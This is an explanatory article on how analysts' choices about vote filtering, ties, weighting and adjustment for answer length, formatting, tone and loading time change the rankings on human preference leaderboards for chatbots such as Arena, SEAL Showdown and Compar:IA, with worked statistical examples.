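# How analyst choices about style adjustment change the conclusions of human preference evaluations of chatbots

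## What does a pairwise preference evaluation measure, and where does the analyst choose?

A pairwise preference evaluation ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers. A person types a prompt, two anonymous AI models respond, and the person picks the better response or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a battle, and the person's verdict is called a vote. An analyst then fits a statistical model to many thousands of votes and publishes the resulting ranking, usually called a leaderboard. The analyst has to decide which votes to keep, how to handle ties, and whether to adjust for the length and formatting of the answers, among other things. Competent analysts make different choices, which can change the ranking.

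Arena is the largest public platform of this kind. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, called Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, and under that name it released its ranking code for anyone to run. It became Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 it counted more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across text, images, video and code.

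Arena is now also a business, valued at $3.1 billion with annualized revenue above $100 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It sells evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs, according to its *FAQ*, so a company whose models appear on the leaderboard can also be a customer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard. The results also appear outside the industry. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), from a weekly bulletin of the Japanese bank, reprints the ranking as a plain numbered list.

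Some of Arena's newer rankings are no longer based directly on votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals launched in July 2026. They rank models using reward models, which are AI models trained on past votes to predict what people would prefer. The text leaderboard still uses votes, as do several smaller platforms: SEAL Showdown, from the data company Scale AI; Compar:IA, which the French government runs; HUMAINE, from the participant-recruitment company Prolific; and MOOVE, where the voters are clinicians.

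### What a vote records

Voters write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the platform's method, that the site suggests no questions and gives no grading rubric, because so many different people could hardly apply one consistently. A voter who can't decide after the first exchange can keep chatting with both models. The voter can choose either model, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the names are revealed count.

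Each vote in a pairwise preference evaluation records which of two answers a person preferred for a prompt they chose, but not why they preferred it. The voter may have run the code in the answers, or may have liked how the bullet points looked.

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judge a random sample of battles again. The students didn't know which model was which, used search engines to verify facts, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The team attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo beat the much smaller Llama 2 13B in 81% of the voters' verdicts, compared with 89% and 87% of the two experts'. The votes therefore carry information about quality,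 but on this sample they understated the gap between strong and weak models.

The paper describes two other limits. The voters are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and their prompts may not resemble the work that businesses give these systems. The study also measured helpfulness but not safety.

### From votes to a rating

A table of win rates for every pair of models would be hard to read and full of gaps, so Arena reduces it to one number per model. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a form of logistic regression that predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

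P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B)))

Here b_A and b_B are the model coefficients, the strengths that the regression assigns to models A and B. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths, so the analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. Fitting the regression means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

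Leaderboards then convert the coefficients to the scale of Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of b multiplies the odds by e, so it is worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. (*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the chess scale only if the strengths are in powers of ten.) A 20-point lead is then 20/174 = 0.115 units, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.115)) = 0.529, so the leading model wins about 53% of decisive votes.

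Gaps on real leaderboards are often about this small. On a version of Arena's text leaderboard that leaves out ties, dated 18 November 2026, the top-ranked model scored 1550 and the fiftieth scored 1479. By the formula, the top-ranked model would beat the fiftieth in about 60% of decisive votes.

Giving each model a single number is a simplification because it assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. In the 2024 paper's win rates, however, Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro in 58% of their battles, Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 54%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 51%. No single ranking can reproduce this cycle. It may well be noise, since the first figure comes from only 74 battles, but the regression would also force a real cycle into a single ranking. Chiang and colleagues compute their margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples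 even when the formula fits the votes imperfectly.

Those margins are confidence intervals. If the evaluation were repeated 100 times with fresh votes, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. The intervals narrow as votes accumulate. On the November board, the top model scored 1550 ± 13 with 3,309 votes, the second scored 1547 ± 7 with 15,792 votes, and the third scored 1533 ± 8. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The third model's interval extends up to 1541, while those of the two models above it start at 1537 and 1540. Neither lies wholly above the third model's interval, so all three models would share first place.

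The interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance in which votes came in. It is calculated with the analyst's processing of those votes held fixed.

### What the rating is an estimate of

Three terms from statistics help in sorting out the choices that follow.

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, which the analyst states before choosing a method. For example, a bus company that wants to know how late its buses run can average over buses or over passengers. If crowded buses run later, the average over passengers will be higher. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, so the company should decide which one it wants before anyone starts counting.

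A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it distorts a comparison that ignores it. For example, people who carry umbrellas have wetter shoes than people who don't, because rain makes people carry umbrellas and also wets their shoes. If we compare people only on rainy days, umbrellas no longer appear to cause wet shoes.

A mediator is something through which a cause acts. For example, exercise lowers blood pressure partly through weight loss. A researcher who compares only people of equal weight will miss that part of the benefit and may underestimate the effect of exercise.

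Chiang and colleagues estimate the model strengths that would best predict votes if every pair of models met equally often. That definition is precise about the pairings, but whose votes are counted, and on what prompts, depends on who visits the site. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, which removes one obvious confounder, because a model can't look strong just because its users ask easy questions. Length and formatting are harder to classify. Much of the argument over style adjustment is about whether they are more like confounders, which distort the comparison, or more like mediators, through which a model affects votes.

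### One vote on its way to the leaderboard

Suppose someone asks two chatbots for a packing list for a week's hiking in Norway. The answer on the left is long, with headings and bullet points, and the one on the right is four plain sentences. The voter picks the left one. The analyst makes at least six choices in turning votes like this into a published ranking. Six choices with only two options each would give 64 possible combinations. Each combination is called a specification, and a multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification and reports all the results.

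Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters that a vote must pass before it counts. One limits the number of conversations kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which removes under 4%. Since September 2025, a third has removed people whose voting looks statistically arbitrary, which requires someone to set a threshold. Chiang and colleagues tested an early detector on 25 users they had identified by hand as anomalous and 25 normal ones. A strict setting flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 anomalous users. A looser setting caught 21 of the 25 but also flagged 8 normal users. The vote on the packing list would probably pass all these filters, but it would not count in a ranking on Arena's "expert" prompts, which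 make up 5.5% of the total.

If the voter had pressed "tie", the analyst would have to choose how to code it. The usual options are to count it as half a win for each side, drop it, or use a larger statistical model that treats a tie as a separate outcome. A vote of "both are bad" also has no winner, so the analyst must decide whether to treat two useless answers the same way as two good ones. Arena's data now mix two practices. Since May 2026, its leaderboards have included battles that interrupt ordinary one-model chats, and Arena uses only the votes from those battles that pick a side.

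The analyst also chooses how much each vote counts. If all votes count equally, a person who votes 200 times has 200 times the influence of a person who votes once, and a country with many enthusiasts outweighs one with few. An analyst could instead give each person equal weight, or weight voters to match some population. Since July 2025, Arena has reweighted battles by model, giving less weight to kinds of battles that appear more often, to treat new or retired models with few battles fairly. This does not adjust for the mix of voters. The reweighting also widened the confidence intervals, which produced more ties in the ranking.

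Analysts adjust for style because of cases like the Norwegian packing list, where the left answer may have won because of its content or because of its bullet points. Style adjustment adds measured differences in such features to the Bradley-Terry regression, and the analyst must choose which features to include. LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran Arena, used answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The raw ranking is the order of models without the adjustment, and the adjusted ranking is the order with it. Arena doesn't apply one policy everywhere. In August 2025 it made the raw ranking the default on its search leaderboard, having noticed that style has different effects there than in ordinary chat.

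The fifth choice is the formula that turns votes into scores. Arena used to report Elo scores, which change slightly after every battle. It switched to Bradley-Terry, which fits all the votes at once, because it gives better statistical estimates. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four ranking methods in which the same votes produced different results depending on the method and its implementation. The analyst can also add terms to the regression. When Arena began to count the battles that interrupt one-model chats, it found that voters there favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a term for each bias, so the packing-list vote, if it came from such a chat, would count as slightly weaker evidence for the answer on the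 left.

Last, the analyst decides how to report the ranks. Arena stopped using shared ranks in November 2025. It now gives each model a separate rank by score, along with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The third model on the November 2026 board has a spread of 1 to 7. A list that copies only the rank column, as MUFG's does, presents the model as clearly third when it may be tied for first.

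Definitions of a tie also differ. Arena's explanation of the new format counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The first model's spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth's is 3 to 11, so they are tied by that definition, although their confidence intervals don't overlap. The second and third models' confidence intervals do overlap, by one point, but the models are 14 points apart with a standard error of roughly 5.4 (treating the two errors as independent), so that one difference would be significant in a conventional test.

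## How is a ranking adjusted for length, formatting and tone?

A style-adjusted Bradley-Terry regression uses the same votes to estimate both how strong each model is and how closely each style feature, such as length, is associated with winning. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a version for Showdown, and Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, built one for about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA. All three use nearly the same formula but measure style differently.

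### The adjusted regression

For a single battle, the formula is:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(X·b + Z·g)

The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). X has one entry per model, which is +1 for the model on the left (A), −1 for the model on the right (B), and 0 for models not in the battle. The list b holds the model coefficients. Multiplying X and b entry by entry and adding the results gives b_A − b_B, so this half of the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

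The other half, which contains Z and g, is new. Z has one entry per style feature, which measures how much more of that feature the left answer has than the right answer (negative if it has less). The list g has one style coefficient per feature. LMSYS's version of Z had four entries, one for length and three for formatting. It measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

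The fitting procedure finds the b and g that together make the observed votes most probable, and the adjusted ranking uses only b. If two answers have the same style, every entry of Z is zero and the formula reduces to sigmoid(b_A − b_B), so a model's adjusted coefficient measures its strength at equal style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies the same method to an automatic benchmark and states the question as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

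Adjusting a ranking for style requires strong assumptions. The regression uses the same style coefficient for every model, which means extra length must help a rambling model as much as a thorough one. The gap between two models must also be the same whatever style they share. If A beats B when both write 100 tokens, A must beat B by the same margin when both write 1,000. A model that is unusually good at short answers violates this assumption, and its adjusted score will be some average of its performance at different lengths.

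The adjustment also adds together the separate effects of each feature. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether pairs of formatting features, such as bold text and headers, had a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate ones. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no such effect in any of the ten pairs, so adding seems reasonable for formatting.

Z can also include variables unrelated to style. LMArena uses the general term "contextual features" in its open-source ranking code, and the corrections Arena made in May 2026 for left-hand position and shared company enter the regression the same way. LMSYS suggested counting words typical of refusals. Scale AI includes the difference in loading time, and found that voters tended to favour the slower answer. It suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern.

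### A worked example

In an invented example, model A leads model B by 0.10, or 17 points, in the raw ranking. This equals the gap between first and third place on Arena's November 2026 board. A's answers are on average 0.6 standard deviations longer than B's, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the length difference across battles.

In 2024, LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. A length advantage of one standard deviation therefore went with 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 = 1.28), which is worth 43 points. For A, the calculation runs as follows:

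- Raw lead of A over B: 0.10, or 17 points.
- Part that length accounts for: 0.6 × 0.249 = 0.15, or 26 points.
- Adjusted lead: 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, or −9 points.

After the adjustment for length, B ranks above A. The raw coefficients predict that A wins 52.5% of decisive votes against B, while the adjusted coefficients predict 48.8% when the responses are equally long.

The subtraction only approximates the adjusted gap. Adding length to the regression changes all the model coefficients at once, and A's strength depends on its battles with every opponent, not only B. The sigmoid is also curved, so the effect of an average length difference isn't quite the average of the effects in separate battles. Finding the exact gap requires refitting the regression.

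Still, dividing a lead by the style coefficient gives a quick check of how fragile the lead is, because the result is the style difference that would erase it. With a length coefficient of 0.249, a 17-point lead disappears if the leader's answers are 0.4 standard deviations longer than its rival's. Erasing a 71-point lead, the distance from first to fiftieth on the November board, would take a difference of 1.6 standard deviations.

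### What counts as longer

Before measuring length, the analyst has to decide which text to measure. People on Compar:IA can keep chatting after they vote, and they did so in 11% of the battles that Zilinskas and colleagues studied. The team counted only the tokens produced up to the vote, since later text can't have influenced it. Before computing the other features, they also removed any marked reasoning that a model had printed before its answer.

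The next decision is how to turn two token counts into one number. LMSYS divides the difference by the sum:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, then puts the result on a standard scale. It chose this form because a 500-token answer is about as long as a 520-token one, while a 40-token answer is very different from a 20-token one. The formula gives 0.02 for 520 against 500 and 0.33 for 40 against 20, so the second difference counts 17 times as much. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, which is 20 in both battles, so the longer answer gets the same boost in each.

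Two other forms start from the plain difference and limit the influence of extreme cases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which is nearly a straight line close to zero and stays between −1 and 1. Zilinskas and colleagues, in their model that includes length, cap the difference at its 1st and 99th percentiles and then standardise it. The table compares all four forms, assuming for illustration a standard deviation of 500 tokens and a cap at 1,500.

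| Source | Length feature | 40 against 20 tokens | 520 against 500 | 3,000 against 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | difference / sum | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Scale AI | difference | 20 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Dubois and colleagues | tanh(difference / standard deviation) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | capped difference / standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.00 |

The adjusted ranking depends on the proportions between the differences in a row, not on their overall scale. If an analyst divides every difference in the row by 500, the style coefficient grows 500-fold and the ranking stays the same. The difference between 3,000 and 500 tokens is about twice as big as the difference between 40 and 20 by LMSYS's measure, but 125 times as big by Scale AI's.

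Some evidence suggests that a relative measure like LMSYS's is closer to how people vote, at least for length. When Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles by answer length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

LMSYS gives the same relative formula for all its features, including formatting. By that formula, if one response has no bold phrases, a single bold phrase in the other counts as much as thirty, because (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) equals (30 − 0) / (30 + 0).

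Analysts also count formatting differently. LMSYS has separate terms for headers, bold text and lists, and Zilinskas and colleagues add code blocks and emoji. Scale AI counts all elements of Markdown, the notation that chat windows turn into visible formatting, together. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned text without Markdown, which Scale AI showed to voters unchanged, so its count partly corrects for how it connects to the models.

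Because of these differences, coefficients from separate leaderboards aren't comparable, and Zilinskas and colleagues give this warning about their own coefficients. They found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning in their French data, compared with 28% in LMSYS's data. The two standard deviations measure different things, and the French regression contains many more features that overlap with length, so the gap doesn't show that French voters care less about length.

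### The automatic benchmark behind the method

LMSYS adapted its adjustment from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with no human voters. The 2024 version of AlpacaEval gave each model the same 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the benchmark reported how often the judge preferred the tested model's answer.

The judge tended to choose longer answers. Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and those answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they prompted it to be concise, its answers won 22.9% of the time.

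One adjustment uses a regression with three terms: the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the predictions gives an adjusted win rate. After this adjustment, telling the baseline to be detailed or concise moved its win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. This is a good test because the underlying model stays the same. It can't show that the remaining gap is an error, though, since a concise answer may also leave out something useful.

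Adjusting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had only a raw ranking at the time, so the improvement suggests that length influenced the GPT-4 judge more than it influenced Arena's voters. It provides little evidence about whether the voters' own preference for length needs correcting.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a path through which a model wins votes, and try to block it. LMSYS calls length a confounder, though it acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Both groups nevertheless remove length in the same way, using a regression that can't show which description is right.

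Dubois and colleagues fit a separate length coefficient for each model, while LMSYS uses one for all models. Separate coefficients can account for some models' extra words being worth more than others', but each is estimated from only one model's 805 comparisons, which makes it easier to distort.

### Using a language model to score tone

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emoji and tone to the adjustment. Measuring tone takes judgement, unlike counting tokens or headers, which a program can do. LMArena gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the full log of each conversation and had it choose one of five labels for the chatbot's tone, from "very negative" to "very positive". It told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was. Each conversation gets only one label, even if the chatbot's tone changes.

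Each label becomes a yes-or-no feature of an answer, and Z holds the differences in these features between the two answers. In LMArena's fit, every tone coefficient was less than a fifth the size of the length coefficient.

Labelling mistakes could partly explain why the estimated effect of tone is so small. Suppose there are only two labels, warm and neutral, equally common, and a warm answer has a true advantage of 0.10. If the labeller gets 15% of each kind wrong at random, 85% of the answers it calls warm really are warm, but so are 15% of those it calls neutral. The regression will then estimate an advantage of about 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.07. The adjustment therefore removes only about 70% of the true advantage, and the other 30% stays in the coefficients of models that tend to answer warmly.

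Labeling mistakes that depend on an answer's content do more harm. In LMArena's sample of a "very negative" answer, a user asks when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. If Gemini tends to label corrections as negative, the tone coefficient will partly measure how voters react to being corrected. LMArena's sample of a "negative" answer scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, so a voter could reject it for its tone or for its error.

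LMArena does not report checking Gemini's tone labels against human judgments. Having people label a few hundred of the same conversations would show how often Gemini mislabels the tone and whether it does so more often for some kinds of answer.

### Where a style coefficient comes from

On Scale AI's Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. We can't tell from these percentages whether voters like long answers or better models write more.

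The regression separates them, up to a point, because each model has its own coefficient. To see how, imagine that every model always wrote answers of one fixed length, L_A for model A and L_B for model B. With the plain difference as the length feature, the number inside the sigmoid would be:

b_A − b_B + g(L_A − L_B) = (b_A + g·L_A) − (b_B + g·L_B)

Any value of g would now fit the votes equally well, because the model coefficients could shift to make up for it. The data couldn't distinguish a strong model from a wordy one. (With LMSYS's relative measure the terms don't cancel exactly, but the estimate of g would then depend on the shape of the formula, which is hardly better.)

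The regression can estimate g because the length of a real model's responses varies from battle to battle. In some battles, A writes more than it usually does, or B writes less. If A wins more often in those battles, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that, without the model terms, one standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, or 44 points. Adding the terms reduced this to 11.0%, or 18 points, and reduced the figure for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%. Much of the apparent preference for bold text and long sentences was therefore a difference between the models that use them and the models that don't.

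The adjustment still involves extrapolation, because it estimates the effect of style from answers that depart from a model's usual style, then applies that estimate to differences between models' usual styles. Those departures aren't random. As LMSYS points out, working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of good reasoning.

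Refusals could also inflate the estimated effect of length. They are usually short, so if voters dislike refusals, short answers will lose more often even if nobody cares about length. The model terms don't correct for this, because the same model answers some prompts and refuses others. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, correctness and prompt difficulty among the factors their regression doesn't control for.

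### When a model always writes long answers

To compare two models at equal length, an analyst ideally needs battles in which their answers are about equally long. Statisticians call this condition positivity, which means that each model must have some chance of producing each style at which the analyst compares them.

Suppose that A always writes between 900 and 1,300 tokens and B between 150 and 300. No battle compares them at equal length, but the regression still produces an adjusted gap. It estimates g from other models and from the small variations in A's and B's answers, then extrapolates the same line across the range from 300 to 900 tokens, where neither model has answers. If extra length matters less once answers are long, as the French data suggest, a straight line in tokens will be wrong over part of that range. The confidence interval does not include this error, because it is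 calculated as if the formula were correct.

The models that adjustment moves furthest tend to be those with the most unusual style, and they are also the most likely to have few comparisons in which both answers are similar in style. On Showdown, Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and the length adjustment lowered their scores the most. But averages don't show how often their answers were as short as their opponents'. A leaderboard could publish how often each pair of models gave answers of similar length, to show how much of an adjusted gap comes from actual comparisons.

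Dubois and colleagues showed how badly extrapolation can go wrong by attacking their own benchmark. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting answers was 3.7%. But because every answer of normal length won and almost all the losing answers were tiny, the regression attributed the losses to length. It predicted that the model would do far better if all its answers were of normal length, and the adjusted win rate rose to 25.9%.

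The remedy was regularisation, a penalty on large length coefficients, which pushes the regression to explain losses first by the model's weakness and only then by length. The win rate under attack fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, while scores without an attack barely changed.

A simpler method, which doesn't use a regression, did worse. It calculates one win rate for the battles in which the model wrote more than the baseline and another for those in which it wrote less, then averages the two. The same attack raised that score by 40.8 points. When one group contains only a few hand-picked answers, those answers determine half the score.

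### When style features occur together

Long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. When features vary together like this, which statisticians call collinearity, it is hard to estimate the separate effect of each one with a regression.

In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when only formatting was included. Adding length reduced it to 0.031 and reduced the coefficient for bold text from 0.056 to 0.019. The length coefficient changed little, from 0.267 on its own to 0.249 with formatting included. Most of the apparent advantage of lists therefore overlapped with the advantage of length, and the regression attributed nearly all of that overlap to length.

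In the French data, the estimate for one formatting feature also depends on which others are in the regression. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested headers alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 9.1% when the regression also included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks. Their full model also includes the proportion of distinct words in an answer, which falls as the answer gets longer because words start to repeat. This measure accounts for some of the association between length and winning, so the length coefficient of 8.3% reflects only part of that association.

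Tone labels are an extreme case because every answer has exactly one of the five, so any four determine the fifth. The analyst can estimate only how the labels compare with one another from the votes, and needs a further rule to set the five individual coefficients.

An adjusted ranking can be more stable than the coefficients used to compute it, because the adjustment uses their combined effect. If an answer gains 0.30 from being one standard deviation above its rival in both length and lists, the regression might attribute 0.25 to length and 0.05 to lists, or 0.15 to each. The adjustment subtracts 0.30 either way from a model that writes long answers full of lists. But it subtracts either 0.25 or 0.15, depending on the split, from a model that writes equally long answers with no more lists than its rivals. The difference is 17 points, as large as the lead in the worked example.

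## How far do rankings move when style is adjusted?

On Arena, Showdown and Compar:IA, adjusting for style leaves most models near their original rank but moves a few a long way. How far a model moves depends on which features the analyst adjusts for and how many other models have almost the same score.

### Arena in 2024

In August 2024, LMSYS ranked Arena's models four ways: with no adjustment, adjusted for length, adjusted for three kinds of formatting, and adjusted for all four features. Length mattered most in the regression with all four features, where one extra standard deviation of length was worth 43 points, compared with 3 to 5 for each kind of formatting.

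Half of the 20 models in LMSYS's table moved two places or fewer under the full adjustment. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell furthest, from 6th to 18th. The table below shows some of the larger moves and two models whose rank did not change.

| Model on Arena, August 2024 | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
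| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

In 2024, Arena still used shared ranks, and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place with four others, so a twelve-place fall then isn't equivalent to one today.

Adjusting for length alone raises Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, by two places, while adjusting for formatting alone raises it by eight, even though length has by far the biggest coefficient. Adjusting for both raises it by six places.

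This pattern would appear if Opus wrote answers that were much plainer than its rivals' but only slightly shorter. Take an invented model whose answers are one standard deviation below its rivals' in lists, headers and bold text, and 0.3 standard deviations below in length. LMSYS's coefficients give it these gains:

- Length only: 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.080, or 14 points.
- Formatting only: 0.111 + 0.044 + 0.056 = 0.211, or 37 points.
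- Both: 0.3 × 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.149, or 26 points.

The formatting-only regression gives the plain model too many points, in a sense, because its coefficients include some of the effect of length. Whether 37 or 26 points is the better figure depends on what the analyst wanted to remove. On Arena's subset of hard prompts, Opus rose from 14th to 7th under all three adjustments.

### Arena since then

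The broad pattern in the 2024 coefficients seems to have lasted. LMArena (2025) found that its style coefficients were fairly stable across votes from April to July 2025. Liu (2026) independently analyzed about 98,000 battles from the same months and found that, of 11 text features, word count best predicted the winner, followed by bold text.

Liu also found that the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller in battles between models of similar strength (overall win rates within five percentage points of each other). Liu's regression has no term for each model, so the coefficient across all battles partly reflects the tendency of stronger models to write more. Close match-ups remove much of that influence, which may be why the coefficient is smaller there.

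Given one random win and one random loss from the close battles, Liu's style features identified the win 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That difference is too small to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

The adjusted ranking was already Arena's default by August 2025, the month in which Arena made its search leaderboard an exception. Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both ways. (Confusingly, Arena now uses "raw rank" for a model's position by score on any leaderboard, adjusted or not. Here "raw" always means without style adjustment.)

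In autumn 2026, Arena's raw and default text leaderboards both had a Google model in first place and five Anthropic models in the top eight, but they ranked some pairs of models in opposite order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Meta's Muse Wonder by 15 points on the raw board but trailed it by 4 on the default board of 18 November.

The difference is most striking for the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose best model ranked 11th on the raw board and 31st on the default one. That model is probably MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had almost the same score on the 22 November board (Arena, 2026), which covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

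The raw board is a few weeks older than the default one, so new votes and new models explain part of these differences. Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the default board, doesn't appear near the top of the raw board, presumably because Arena hadn't added it yet. Xiaomi's rank was also uncertain, with a spread of 5 to 24 on the raw board and 13 to 54 on the default one. A cleaner comparison would fit both regressions to the same votes.

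### Showdown

Scale AI runs Showdown inside its own chat application, where registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally invites a user to compare two answers, one from the model they were already using and one from an opponent selected by a sampling rule. The user can decline only before seeing either answer, so nobody can skip a comparison because the answers look bad. The two answers load side by side without model names, and after the vote the conversation continues from the winning answer.

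Showdown's design differs from Arena's in ways that could matter for style. People come to Showdown to get something done, and the vote interrupts them. Most aren't enthusiasts. Scale AI reports that about 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer, and that people with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of the activity. Only 12.4% of their prompts involved coding. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and the regression includes a term for the model already in the conversation, in case familiarity helps it.

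The first leaderboard, from 20 September 2025, had 13 entries. Scale AI published each entry's rank under four adjustments: loading time, length, formatting, and all three together.

| Model on Showdown, September 2025 | Raw rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
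| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first place to fourth under the full style adjustment, and length accounts for nearly all of the fall. Adjusting for length alone also moves it to fourth, while adjusting for formatting alone leaves it first.

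Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank depends heavily on which features the analyst adjusts for. It rises from fifth to third when the analyst adjusts for either loading time or formatting alone, falls to tenth for length alone, and is eighth for all three together. An analyst who reported only one of these adjustments could accurately say that removing the effect of style helps the model or that it hurts it, depending on the feature chosen. OpenAI's o3 rises four places when the analyst adjusts for formatting, because its answers often arrived as plain text, but returns to its original rank when the analyst adds length and loading time to the regression.

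Loading time matters most for "thinking" models, which keep voters waiting while they write out their reasoning. Showdown tested three Claude models with and without thinking. In the raw ranking, the two versions of Opus 4.1 shared a rank, as did the two versions of Opus 4. After the full adjustment, each thinking version scored 26 to 42 points below its non-thinking version.

Scale AI attributes this to the slowness of the thinking versions. Length seems to be involved too, because in its own rankings, adjusting for length alone puts Opus 4 third and its thinking version eighth, the same as the full adjustment, while adjusting for loading time alone puts them seventh and ninth. Longer answers also take longer to load, so it will be hard to separate the two effects in the regression, as it is with length and lists.

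The case for removing the effect of loading time is stronger than the case for removing the effect of length, because a faster server would shorten the wait without changing the answer. If voters take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, a company could gain votes by slowing its model down, and few people would want a model to rank higher for that reason.

### Compar:IA

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Battles work much as they do on Arena, and a visitor can continue for several turns before voting. The site paired the models at random in 72% of the decisive battles. The visitor chose the pair in another 19%, and most of the rest were deliberate pairings of a large model with a small one.

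Zilinskas and colleagues used only the French-language votes that picked a winner from Compar:IA's July 2026 data release. For the formatting analysis, they also excluded three models with fewer than 100 battles each, leaving 137,113 battles and 116 models.

Bold text had the strongest association of the five formatting features. One standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, or 30 points, compared with 9.1% for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji. Code blocks made no detectable difference. (The association with bold text is much weaker in conversations of more than one turn.)

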